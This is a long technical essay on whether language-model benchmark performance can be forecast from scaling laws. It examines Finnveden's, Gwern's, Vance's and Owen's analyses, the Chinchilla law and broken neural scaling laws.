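Near-optimal scores seemed to require at least 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, at a cost of about $1 billion. Finnveden would have been somewhat surprised if a 100-fold increase had been enough, but he thought a second 100-fold increase might be. He thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to 1 million times as much compute would be enough, which would cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion at 2020 prices.

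He then took off perhaps one order of magnitude for better software, after allowing for possible bottlenecks such as a shortage of text, which left $10–100 billion. He took off another for cheaper hardware over the next five to ten years, which left $1–10 billion. Neither discount is well supported. The price of computing had fallen tenfold every three or four years over the previous four or five decades, but it had done so only once in the last twelve years. On software, he wrote that he would not be surprised by methods one or two orders of magnitude more efficient within five years.

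The supply of text limited training more than the discount suggests. Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text, held a little over a trillion tokens, and Finnveden thought developers could find at least ten times as much elsewhere, in books, emails and video. The models in the last two rows of the table would need roughly 36 and 97 trillion tokens. Finnveden said he would not be shocked if switching to poorer sources made training up to ten times more expensive, which would cancel one of his two discounts.

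Using GPT-3 cost one cent per 250 tokens. If the price rises in proportion to model size, the models in the last two rows would cost about 3.5 and 13 cents a word, within the 3 to 30 cents that freelance writers charged. Finnveden estimated that a tenfold fall in running costs would bring the price below one cent.

He expected a model with near-optimal scores to be more than good enough to automate much customer service, personal assistance and routine research help, but probably not most economic activity. Its size would be close to the median size in Ajeya Cotra's draft model of when transformative AI will arrive.

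A language researcher who commented on the projection doubted even the modest version. People often disagree about the right answers on SuperGLUE, so a model that matches their scores mostly shows that people are unreliable on the test. Google's T5 model, after special training on the tasks, already scored about as well as humans but had not had a transformative effect. Finnveden replied that an error rate of 0.1 to 1 per cent would be fine for many tasks, but agreed that GPT-3 scaled up a millionfold could not do the work of a journalist or a manager. Extending the curves further could not settle their disagreement, which was about how much a high score matters.

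### Gwern's shortcut through human-level loss

The pseudonymous writer Gwern skipped the benchmarks. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) uses Kaplan's law for compute:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

with C in petaflop-days. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much compute gives 1.24. As far as Gwern could tell, that would still fall short of human level, and the essay declines to predict which abilities would come with it.

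In an online discussion the same year, Gwern assumed that a human-level model would have half GPT-3's loss, or 0.86. Solving the equation for C gives about 8 × 10⁹ petaflop-days, or 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. The compute of the largest AI projects had been doubling every 3.4 months. Gwern counted 22 doublings (21 is closer), which take 6.3 years, and arrived at 2027, but said this seemed "a little unlikely". A second estimate used cost. If GPT-3 cost $5 million, the human-level model would cost about $10 trillion in 2020. If the cost of a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, the model would cost $1 billion by 2038.

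The projection's weak point is its assumption that the loss must halve. Because the scaling exponent is small, halving the loss takes about two million times the compute, while cutting it by a third takes under 5,000 times. Gwern got the factor of two from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. GPT-3's perplexity on LAMBADA was 1.92, and Gwern guessed that a human's would be close to 1. But perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so halving perplexity means subtracting 0.69 nats from the loss, not dividing the loss by two. Subtracting 0.69 from GPT-3's general loss gives a target of 1.04 instead of 0.86, which lowers the required compute from 2.2 million times GPT-3's to about 40,000 times.

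Finnveden also objected that GPT-3's loss on LAMBADA was falling much faster than its loss on ordinary text, that nobody had a source for the human figure, and that Gwern had not allowed for the point where Kaplan's compute law breaks down. Finnveden concluded that about 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 3,000 times GPT-3's compute, might bring human-level error rates on the benchmarks most like next-word prediction. If progress on LAMBADA slowed to the general rate, reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ FLOP.

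A later experiment undermines the idea that models have yet to reach human level at next-token prediction. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages of web text. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant, and the seven people who made over 500 guesses each did no better than average.

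Part of this gap arises because people aren't used to tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They also estimated human perplexity by asking people how likely one token was compared with another, and again people did worse than small models. That result is less reliable, because the method penalizes people who are bad at stating probabilities. Still, GPT-3 had very probably passed human level at predicting tokens before Gwern calculated how far it was from that level. A model can predict text better than people and still be worse at most of what people do with text, so human-level loss is a poor indicator of human-level ability.

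The compute trend did not hold either. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 64 times GPT-3's compute. That is six doublings in 34 months, compared with the ten the trend would have given.

### The checks against PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

*PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022) first tested Finnveden's curves against PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. Google did not publish PaLM's loss, so Finnveden inferred it from the model's size and data using Kaplan's law. He then compared PaLM's benchmark scores with S-curves fitted to the GPT-3 models alone.

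In May 2023 he added PaLM-2 and GPT-4, using curves refitted to include PaLM. The figures for PaLM-2's size and training data came from a press leak, and its scores were for prompts with one worked example. The figure for GPT-4's compute was Epoch's estimate, and OpenAI had published scores for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the curve | On the curve | Below the curve | Average |
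|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | SuperGLUE | Common-sense reasoning, reading | Sentence completion, Winograd (pronouns), question answering | On trend |
| PaLM-2 | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | Roughly as for PaLM | Roughly as for PaLM | Roughly as for PaLM | On trend, within the uncertainty about compute |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | ARC (school science) | HellaSwag (everyday events) | WinoGrande (pronouns), DROP (reading and arithmetic) | On trend |

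PaLM also made large gains on ANLI, the adversarial test that Finnveden had declined to extrapolate. He found this unsurprising because scores on the test had still been near the bottom of an S-curve.

The averages held up better than the individual curves, but he did not rely on them much because the weighting was arbitrary and the fit was worse than it looked. Developers had improved their methods since GPT-3, so a model that scored exactly on a curve drawn for 2020 methods was somewhat below trend. For this reason, he judged PaLM to be below trend and GPT-4 to be perhaps slightly below.

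The PaLM comparison has a bias in the other direction. Finnveden noted that GPT-3's loss was slightly higher than Kaplan's law predicted. If the same was true of PaLM, he underestimated its loss and compared its benchmark scores with projections that were too high.

The tests also covered only small increases in compute. PaLM used eight times GPT-3's compute and GPT-4 used 64 times, while the forecast concerned increases of a thousandfold to a millionfold. By 2023 the four benchmarks available for GPT-4 were almost saturated, so any reasonable curve would have come close to its scores. The checks are decent evidence that an average over many tasks moves smoothly for one or two orders of magnitude of compute, but they provide little evidence about the next three or four.

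### What the Chinchilla law did to the compute axis

Chinchilla's training method reaches a given loss with less compute than Kaplan's, so models should reach a given loss or benchmark score earlier than forecasts based on Kaplan's method predict. They should reach a given number of parameters later, because Chinchilla's method uses more data per parameter.

In the discussion under the PaLM post, a commenter estimated the first effect by overlaying graphs from the Chinchilla paper and extending the lines by eye. Results that took 10²⁷ FLOP under Kaplan's law seemed to take only 10²⁵ under Chinchilla's, a hundredfold reduction. The commenter found this hard to believe, because it would put superhuman benchmark scores only about one order of magnitude away, and said that if the figure was right, it was a reason to trust the method less.

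Finnveden objected that the graph used Kaplan's original split between parameters and data, whereas his own projection already had data growing faster. He also objected that the losses in the two papers were not comparable, since only Chinchilla's formula has a floor.

His first objection accounts for most of the hundredfold. For each model in the cost table above, the Chinchilla formula gives a reducible loss based on its parameters and tokens, and we can then calculate the least compute needed to reach the same loss. With the constants printed in the Chinchilla paper, the saving is about eightfold for the $1 billion model, 17-fold for the $100 billion model and 25-fold for the $1 trillion model. With the constants that Besiroglu's team later re-estimated, it is only two- to fourfold. Both calculations are rough because they apply the formula to models thousands of times larger than any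 in the fit, but neither gives a saving close to a hundredfold.

For the 2023 graphs, Finnveden replaced the old axis with Chinchilla's reducible loss. Putting PaLM's size and data directly into the Chinchilla formula gives a reducible loss of 0.23. A developer who divided compute as the formula recommends could reach that loss with about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, under a third of what Google used. Finnveden treated the GPT-3 models differently, because the formula would have overestimated how much the small ones gained from their 300 billion training tokens. Finnveden took each model's measured loss, worked out the smallest size and data that would produce it under Kaplan's law, and put those into the Chinchilla formula. For the smallest models, the compute figures from this method and the direct method differ by a factor of about four.

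When asked how far away the top of the scale was, he preferred to use the graph with only GPT-3 and PaLM, which covered the most benchmarks. On that graph, an average of 90 per cent appeared to be about one order of magnitude away and 95 per cent about three. Starting from GPT-4, that means 2 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The second figure is just short of the $100 billion row in the 2020 table. So if he had meant 95 per cent by near-optimal, his estimate after three years of new models and a new scaling law was close to the low end of his original range.

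## Whether past gains on a task predict the next ones

Finnveden's averages held up better than his curves for individual benchmarks. Alyssa Vance (2022), in *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, asked whether performance on single tasks can be forecast. She had hoped to plot each task's score against model size and extend the curve to find the size needed for human performance. She concluded that this can't work because a task's recent improvement gives no information about its improvement in the next model.

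### Vance's test

If some tasks are easier for language models than others, the easier ones should improve faster from each model to the next. A task that gained a lot between a small model and a medium one should then also gain a lot between the medium model and a large one. Random variation would weaken the pattern, but across many tasks the two gains should still be positively correlated.

Vance tested whether past gains on a task predict later ones, using scores that developers had published for Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, and found that every correlation was close to zero. For Gopher, she compared each task's gain from a small model to the 7-billion-parameter version with its gain from there to the 280-billion-parameter version. She did this on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by researchers, and on the exam subjects of MMLU. She also tested whether gains within the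 Gopher series predicted gains from Gopher to Chinchilla. For PaLM, she compared the step from 8 to 62 billion parameters with the step from 62 to 540 billion. The earlier gains explained 4 per cent of the variation in the later ones (R² = 0.04), and another 30 language tests gave much the same result.

A correlation of zero between successive gains puzzled Vance more than a negative one would have. If all tasks were equally hard and scores differed only by luck, a task on which the middle model happened to do well would show a large gain up to that model and a small one after it, so the correlation would be negative. Differences in difficulty push the correlation up and could offset this effect, but Vance thought it unlikely that the two would cancel every time. She compared task scores to a stock market index, which rises over the years although nobody can predict its next movement.

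The comparison with an index also shows how limited the claim is. Someone who accepts it can still forecast every task by adding the average gain to its latest score, but can't use past gains to pick out the tasks that will improve more than average. If the claim is right, drawing a separate curve for each benchmark is wasted effort, because it extends each task's own trend.

The Chinchilla comparison is the weakest of her tests. Gopher and Chinchilla had the same compute budget, so Chinchilla is not a step up in scale. The comparison shows whether the tasks that gained from more parameters also gained from having fewer parameters and more data, and there is no strong reason to expect that they would. The PaLM comparison is cleaner because its two steps are similar in size, about eightfold and ninefold.

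### How much noise can explain

Most of the commenters' objections to the post were about noise. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, though one has 1,534. If a model gets half the answers right, the choice of questions alone gives its score a standard deviation of 5 percentage points with 100 questions and 1.3 points with 1,534. One commenter pointed out that MMLU's own developers advise against drawing conclusions from single subjects and recommend using four broad categories instead.

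Gwern, who made the human-level forecast described earlier, added that retraining the same model from a different random starting point would also change its scores. He thought that comparing one pair of models gives a single observation, however many tasks the comparison covers. Nobody would claim that splitting the tasks into individual questions gives 100,000 observations, so it is doubtful that 62 tasks give 62.

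Vance replied that tasks are not arbitrary bundles of questions, since two questions from the same BIG-bench task are much more alike than two from different tasks. She also repeated that noise should make the correlation negative. When she simulated 60 tasks with varying amounts of noise, heavy noise did produce negative correlations, and correlations of exactly zero were unusual.

Some algebra shows how strong this reply is. The middle model's score counts towards the first gain and against the second, so an error in it pushes the two gains in opposite directions. Suppose that each task has a true gain that is the same in both steps, that true gains vary between tasks with variance S, and that every measured score has independent noise with variance V. Then

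correlation = (S − V) / (S + 2V)

The correlation is −0.5 when gains differ only because of noise (S = 0) and +1 when there is no noise (V = 0). It is zero when S equals V, meaning that true gains vary across tasks about as much as a single score varies by chance.

So Vance is right that pure noise can't explain her results. As one reader pointed out, a correlation near zero means there is just enough signal to offset the noise. But the two don't have to cancel exactly. With 60 tasks, a correlation between about −0.25 and +0.25 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the formula gives values in that range whenever S is between 0.4 and 2 times V. The tests also overlap, since the two Gopher comparisons share the same models, as do the two PaLM comparisons. Five near-zero results are therefore less of a coincidence than they seem. Some tasks may be easier than others, and improve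 faster every time, without this showing up in such noisy scores.

The smallest Gopher models show the pattern that random noise would produce. Vance credits Tamay Besiroglu, who later worked on the refit of the Chinchilla formula, with noticing that the correlation turns negative when the 1-billion-parameter model is used to predict the 7-billion one. She suggested that scale may not help at all with these tasks at such small sizes, in which case the differences between the models would be random.

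One reader measured progress by the fall in the logarithm of the error rate, which is closer to how scaling laws describe loss, and found a tighter relationship for Gopher, particularly among the smaller models. The reader didn't say whether the relationship was positive or negative. Vance treated it as more reversion to the mean, which would make it negative and no help to a forecaster looking for trends that continue. Only one reader reported a positive relationship, for PaLM, and gave no figure. An R² of 0.04 corresponds to a correlation of 0.2 or −0.2, so a weak positive relationship is possible.

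### Percentages, logits and models that guess

Gwern also objected to measuring gains in percentage points. A rise from 50 to 55 per cent removes a tenth of a model's errors, while a rise from 90 to 95 removes half of them. A common remedy is to convert each score p into its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. In logits, the rise from 90 to 95 is nearly four times as large as the rise from 50 to 55.

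Vance repeated the Gopher tests with logits and still found no correlation. For MMLU, she first subtracted 14 per cent, the lowest score any model had on any subject, to reduce distortion near the bottom of the scale, but again found none. She also did not think that scores were too close to the maximum to keep rising, since few were above 90 per cent and the averages were between 25 and 75 per cent.

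The objection about guessing is harder to answer. Several readers noticed that models with up to 7 billion parameters scored close to 25 per cent on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. That would mean the first gain in the Gopher comparison was mostly random and could not have predicted the next one. Vance replied that the 400-million and 7-billion-parameter models differed significantly overall, with a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁷. But the test depends on the gains on single tasks, which can be mostly noise even when the average over some 60 tasks shows a clear gain.

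Another reader used the Chinchilla data to predict the largest model's score on each MMLU subject from the scores of three smaller models. The three together explained 8 per cent of the variation, and the second-largest model alone explained 7 per cent. The reader then noticed that the smaller models were at chance level here as well, so the MMLU results are poor evidence for either side, even though the low percentages seem to support Vance.

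### What perfectly regular curves would show

Another explanation, raised repeatedly in the discussion, is that performance on each task follows an S-curve, and the published models happen to fall at different points on the curves for different tasks. A small example shows the result Vance's test would give if this were exactly true and the data had no noise.

Take Finnveden's S-curve with a slope of k = 4, and let x be the logarithm (base 10) of the number of parameters. Each task's score then climbs from 12 to 88 per cent over the tenfold increase in size centred on its midpoint, where the score is 50 per cent. Five tasks that differ only in their midpoints, measured on models with 10⁹, 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ parameters, give these results in percentage points:

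| Midpoint (parameters) | Score at 10⁹ | Score at 10¹⁰ | Score at 10¹¹ | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 98.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| 10⁹ | 50.0 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 48.2 | 1.8 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1.8 | 50.0 | 98.2 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.0 | 1.8 | 50.0 | 1.8 | 48.2 |
| 10¹² | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

The correlation between the two columns of gains depends on which tasks are in the benchmark:

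| Midpoints included | Correlation between gains |
|---|---|
| 10⁹, 10¹⁰, 10¹¹ | −0.50 |
| 10⁸, 10⁹, 10¹⁰, 10¹¹ | +0.02 |
| All five | +0.19 |
| 10⁸, 10¹⁰, 10¹² | Almost +1 |

Every task here follows the same law exactly, yet the correlation can be negative, positive or close to zero. The middle three tasks give the same correlation as pure noise, so a negative correlation doesn't prove that scores are random. One reader began a more general version of this calculation, with random midpoints and slopes, and came to think that the correlation could be positive or negative depending on the ranges chosen.

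The example shows that zero correlation between past and later gains does not mean progress is irregular. The test also leaves out the level a task has already reached. The tasks with midpoints at 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ both gained 48.2 points in the first step, but the first now scores 98.2 per cent and has almost nothing left to gain, while the second scores 50 and will gain another 48 in the next step. Someone who knew the shape and slope of the curves could work out every later score from a single earlier one, without using past gains.

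However, the example doesn't explain Vance's results with logits. On a logit scale, an S-curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent becomes a straight line, so each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount. If slopes differ between tasks, the steep ones gain more in both steps and the correlation is +1. Vance found a correlation of zero, so something besides S-curves must be involved. Noise and guessing are obvious candidates. On a four-option test, guessing keeps the logit near −1.1 until models are large enough to do the task, and then it starts to rise. A reader who rescaled PaLM's scores to a range of 13 to 95 per cent before taking logits got slightly better predictions, but still found them "confusingly low".

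The example is also of little help to a forecaster who doesn't know the curves in advance. At 10¹⁰ parameters, the tasks in the bottom two rows score 1.8 and 0.03 per cent, and their next gains are 48 points and 2 points. On a 100-question test, those scores amount to about two right answers and none. If guessing earns 25 per cent, random variation of about 4 points hides the difference. So the tasks that models can't yet do, which are often the ones a forecaster is most interested in, could follow perfectly regular curves and still be unpredictable in practice.

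Another reader put the argument in terms of three states: a model is guessing at a task, improving at it, or has levelled off. If the improving phase rarely lasts for more than a hundredfold increase in size, models will improve on few tasks in both of two widely spaced steps, and the correlation between the gains will be close to zero. Vance's conclusion would then hold for outsiders, who see only the few sizes a developer publishes, but not for someone with results from many models in between.

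### Owen's back-test

David Owen, in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), had results from many models. He collected scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, covering five orders of magnitude of training compute. His method has four steps:

1. Put each model's parameters and training tokens into a scaling law to estimate its loss.
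2. Convert the loss into scaled compute, the smallest amount of compute that would reach the same loss with the best division between parameters and data. A model whose developer divided compute badly therefore counts as a smaller one.
3. Fit an S-curve to benchmark scores against scaled compute.
4. Hide the models with the most scaled compute, fit the curve to the rest, and compare its predictions with the hidden scores.

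*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the curve as a logistic function of the logarithm of compute. Finnveden had fitted the same shape to loss. Owen preferred simple curves because he usually had only tens of data points per task.

Predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the more difficult BIG-Bench tasks, were off by 6 percentage points on average when made one order of magnitude ahead. The error grew gradually as the predictions reached further. When all the models in the fit scored poorly, a later steep rise was hard to predict, as sharp breaks generally are by extrapolation.

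A forecast that is off by a few points in the score can be far off in the compute needed to reach a given score. Owen took human-level performance on BIG-Bench to be a score of 80 per cent. His curve put that score at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, with a 90 per cent chance of reaching it by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about eight times as much. If compute grows fourfold a year, an eightfold increase takes a year and a half.

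Individual tasks were less predictable. Over half had errors below 10 per cent, but some had much larger errors, particularly those scored by multiple choice. The curves still did significantly better than chance, and better than a simple average for each task. Owen, whose series was longer, thought earlier analyses had found progress unpredictable because they looked at too few models.

This result is more relevant to the title of Vance's post than to her test. A past average is easy to beat when scores are rising, because it lags behind them. Her claim suggests a harder baseline, which adds the average gain across tasks to each task's latest score. Beating the easy baseline shows that curves fitted to many models contain useful information about single tasks, but it doesn't show that a task that has improved faster than others will keep doing so, because the curve also uses the task's latest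 score. This hardly matters for someone who only wants a forecast, but it matters for Vance's original question of why no tasks seemed consistently easy.

### Why averages are easier to predict

The five tasks in the example show one reason why an average score can be easier to predict than the score on a single task. Their average is 30 per cent at 10⁹ parameters, 50 per cent at 10¹⁰ and 70 per cent at 10¹¹. It rises 20 points with each tenfold increase in parameters, while single tasks gain anything from 0 to 48 points. Because the tasks' midpoints are spread out, some task is always in its steep phase, and a forecaster can predict the average without knowing which one.

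The spread of midpoints also limits how far the trend can continue. At 10¹² parameters the average would be about 90, still on the line, but at 10¹³ it would be just under 100, while the line would reach 110. The average rises steadily only as long as the benchmark contains tasks of the right difficulty for the next model. If the benchmark's designers had left out the hard tasks, the average would have flattened sooner.

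Averaging also cancels errors. Suppose that predictions for single tasks have a typical error of s and that the errors of any two tasks have a correlation of ρ. The typical error for an average over n tasks is then

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With s at 20 points, 25 tasks and independent errors, this comes to 4 points. If the errors on different tasks have a correlation of 0.1, it rises to 7.4, and adding more tasks can't bring it below 6.3, because errors that all tasks share don't average out. If a developer finds a better training method, or if the estimate of a model's compute is wrong, every prediction misses in the same direction.

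Models that score well on one task also tend to score well on others. Kearns reports that Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between scores on different tasks across 29 models. Ilić and Gignac found 0.73 across 591 models. These correlations are between scores, so they are compatible with Vance's near-zero correlations between successive gains. Bigger models are usually better at most tasks, and Kearns argues that the common factor in such data is largely a proxy for model size. Averaging scores across tasks keeps this common factor, which compute predicts well, and loses much of what is specific to each task.

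ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) directly measured the effect of averaging, though with working time instead of model size. Five AI agents each had 12 hours to work on 134 long tasks, such as software projects, optimization problems and mathematical proofs, and could use feedback to improve their work. On single tasks, some scores rose gradually, some stayed flat for hours and then jumped, and some followed no clear pattern. When the researchers averaged scores over all 134 tasks, an S-curve in the logarithm of time explained at least 99.7 per cent of the variation for every agent. The fit's error fell steadily as they averaged over more tasks.

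Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours also predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within one point. This is a fairly easy test, because 12 hours is less than twice 6.5. The curves are also smoother than they would otherwise be, because each score is the agent's best result so far and can't fall. Forecasting across a tenfold increase in compute, as in Owen's back-test, is much harder.

### Later evidence on single tasks

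Newer studies of single tasks mostly confirm that many are hard to predict, and they help explain why. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend. The standard was fairly strict, since scores had to fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and even a clean S-curve with a steep middle counted as a failure.

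Lourie and colleagues also compared results on ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three of the tasks behaved differently in the two studies. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, perhaps because the groups had set up the test differently (one used fewer answer choices). Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend across the narrow range of losses in one study and a clearer trend across the wider range in the other. This supports Gwern's complaint that a trend can't be seen from two or three models close together in scale.

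A curve can fit a model's past scores well and still forecast later ones badly. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), an S-curve matched the scores of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, on the pronoun test WinoGrande over the first 80,000 training steps. Extended to 1.4 million steps, or about 18 times the training compute, the curve overshot the actual score by 11 points. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports a more successful back-test on one benchmark, where fits to models trained with less compute gave useful forecasts within about two orders of magnitude of the target model's compute but became unreliable beyond that. The distance over which a forecast for one task can be trusted therefore varies.

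The problem is worst when the small models score close to zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted S-curves to the smaller members of several model families and predicted the largest member's score on GSM8K (school mathematics), AIME (competition mathematics) or Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). The median error was 21 points. They chose cases in which some models in a family scored zero and others didn't, so this is an estimate for hard cases, not for tasks in general.

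Van Adrichem and colleagues reduced the error to 4.3 points by making the questions easier. In the main version of their method, the model sees part of a worked solution with the answer removed, so that even small models get some questions right. Scores rise smoothly with both the amount of help and model size. They fit one formula to scores across both variables, then set the help to zero to predict the score on the original test. In another version, a stronger model influences the choice of each token. Using this version and models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP to within 3 points of its actual score of 25.9 per cent. An ordinary fit to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points.

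These results suggest that small models differ in how close they are to solving a hard task, and that the ordinary score doesn't capture these differences. The two bottom rows of the S-curve example have the same problem. So some of the unpredictability Vance found may come from the tests rather than from the models' progress, although her data aren't enough to tell how much.

Results from other models and tasks can also help predict a model's score on a single task. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) used BIG-bench results from 51 models to predict scores they had held back. Their predictions explained over 95 per cent of the variation in those scores when they held back scores at random, and 86 per cent when they held back whole combinations of model family and task.

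Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, come closest to testing whether a task's past scores help predict its later ones. They trained a small neural network on thousands of accuracy curves from open models, then showed it a task's scores from the first 20 per cent of a new training run and had it predict the rest. One version received only the past scores and the amount of compute between them. On nine of the ten benchmarks they list, it had smaller errors than an S-curve fitted to that task, even though the S-curve received the model's true later loss. On HellaSwag, its average error was 0.9 points, compared with 4.0 for the S-curve. On the tenth benchmark, WinoGrande, the two were nearly level. On BoolQ, predicting from past scores was only a little better than always guessing the benchmark's average.

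So a task's history can help with prediction, contrary to the broadest reading of Vance's claim. But Hu and colleagues' network uses past levels as well as past gains, and it has learned the usual shape of the curves from other models. It also predicts later stages of the same training run, over a fivefold increase in compute, while Vance compared separately trained models that differed in size by a factor of 8 to 40.

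## Sudden improvements and the limit they set on extrapolation

The hardest tasks to forecast are those on which scores stay flat and then climb steeply. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) measured how much of such a climb a forecaster has to see to predict the rest. They trained a very small language model on sets of 144 to 1,008 four-digit addition problems, and averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each size. Performance improved slowly until the training set had about 415 problems, and much faster after that. Their formula could predict the later results only if it was fitted to data that included some training sets of at least 720 problems, well past the point where improvement sped up.

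### A scaling law with bends in it

The formula used by Caballero and his co-authors joins several power laws, which are straight lines on log-log axes, with smooth bends that they call breaks. With one break it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c × f)

where y is a measure of performance, such as the error rate, and x is whatever the developer increases, such as compute, parameters or training data. The constants have these meanings:

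- a is the value that y approaches as x grows without limit, like the irreducible loss in the Chinchilla formula.
- b sets the height of the curve.
- c₀ is the steepness of the first straight stretch. It is zero if the smallest models are only guessing.
- d is the value of x at which the break occurs.
- c is the change in steepness at the break.
- f sets how gradual the break is. A small f gives a sharp corner.

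When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the formula is an ordinary power law with a floor. When x is far above d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(−c), so the steepness changes from c₀ to c₀ + c. Each further break adds another bracket with its own c, d and f. If c is negative enough, performance gets worse with scale for a while, which a simple power law can't represent.

Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four simpler ones on an existing benchmark of scaling data. They fitted each formula to results from the smaller training sets and used it to predict results for the larger ones. Their formula extrapolated best in 69 per cent of the image-classification cases and 75 per cent of the language cases, while the next-best formula did so in 14 and 10 per cent. On one ImageNet test, its typical error was under 1 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for a plain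 power law. On one test with Caltech101, another image collection, its error was higher than the power law's, at about 23 per cent compared with 14.

The language result is weaker evidence about benchmark scores than it seems, because half of the 20 cases concern the loss, which simple formulas already predict fairly well. The other ten are BIG-Bench tasks, all for one model size, and the broken law did best on seven of them.

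Caballero and colleagues accept that a formula with enough breaks can fit any smooth curve, which leads to the objection that a good fit proves nothing. They reply that they judge the formula on points that were not used to fit it, and that it usually needs only a few breaks. To choose the number of breaks, they suggest setting aside the few points at the largest scale available for fitting and keeping the number that predicts those points best.

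The broken law worked well on the data Caballero's team tested, but it did less well in a later comparison. Hu and colleagues, whose neural network predicts scores from the early part of a training run, also fitted broken laws and S-curves relating loss to accuracy. The broken law had a smaller average error than the S-curve on four of ten benchmarks and a larger one on the other six. For both, errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar models. The two teams' results are compatible, because Hu's team fitted each curve to many models and applied it to others, whereas Caballero's team extended a single series. Hu's result is more relevant to a forecaster who wants to apply a curve fitted to one developer's models to another's.

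### Why more training runs don't remove the limit

Random variation between runs only partly explains why the addition forecast needed data from so far past the break. Caballero and colleagues generated noise-free points from their fitted curve, as if they had averaged over infinitely many runs. The fit still failed unless it included points from about 415 examples upwards, compared with 720 when the data included noise.

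The formula itself shows why. Suppose that c is 5, and compare the full curve with what it would be if the break did not exist:

| Position | Sharp break (f = 0.1) | Gradual break (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the way to the break | No visible difference | 38% lower |
| Half way | 0.05% lower | 87% lower |
| At the break | 29% lower | 97% lower |
| Twice as far as the break | 97% lower | 99.6% lower |

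A sharp break in the curve is harder to detect in advance than a gradual one because it barely changes the curve beforehand. Halfway to the break, the difference is only 0.05 per cent. If single runs vary by 5 per cent, a forecaster would need about 10,000 runs at that point just to make the random error as small as the difference. A quarter of the way to the break, the forecaster would need about 11 billion.

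In the noise-free simulation, Caballero and his colleagues used a standard fitting program on exact data, and it could not recover the curve's constants. This does not prove that prediction is impossible, because any stretch of an exactly known curve of this kind mathematically determines all its constants. But no real experiment will come close to that precision.

They draw three implications:

- If a break is sharp enough, the data have to reach a certain scale before anyone can extrapolate accurately past it, even with infinitely many training runs.
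- If another sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest run, there is currently no way to extrapolate past that one.
- Data from well below an earlier sharp break are often useless for predicting what happens above it. There are exceptions, such as when only one data point lies above the break, since a single point can't determine a curve.

The second implication matters most for long-range forecasts. A curve that correctly predicted the last three models may have done so because no break occurred over that range, so its success is no evidence about the next break. The distance of the extrapolation is less of a problem in itself, since Caballero and colleagues also report an accurate extrapolation of benchmark performance to scales more than 100,000 times larger than any used to fit the curve.

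The limit is also a bigger problem for large language models than for small addition models. Going from 415 examples to 720 takes almost no effort, but developers of large models often release only a few sizes, each several times larger than the last. Caballero and colleagues fitted their formula to seven model sizes from the GPT-3 tables and used it to predict the eighth. It worked for some tasks, but for many others the scores were so noisy that they would have needed considerably more than seven points. With one break, the formula has six constants, so seven points leave almost no data to check the fit.

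### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

How much this limit matters depends on how often sharp breaks occur, which researchers have disputed since 2022. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a large model's loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. Any one task involves a tiny part of what a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss barely changes.

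Their clearest example is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right, the 13-billion model got 8 per cent and the 175-billion model got 80 per cent. They also cite Gopher's rise on MMLU from near chance to 60 per cent. This is weaker evidence, because there are no published results between about 7 and 280 billion parameters, so a gradual improvement would look just as abrupt.

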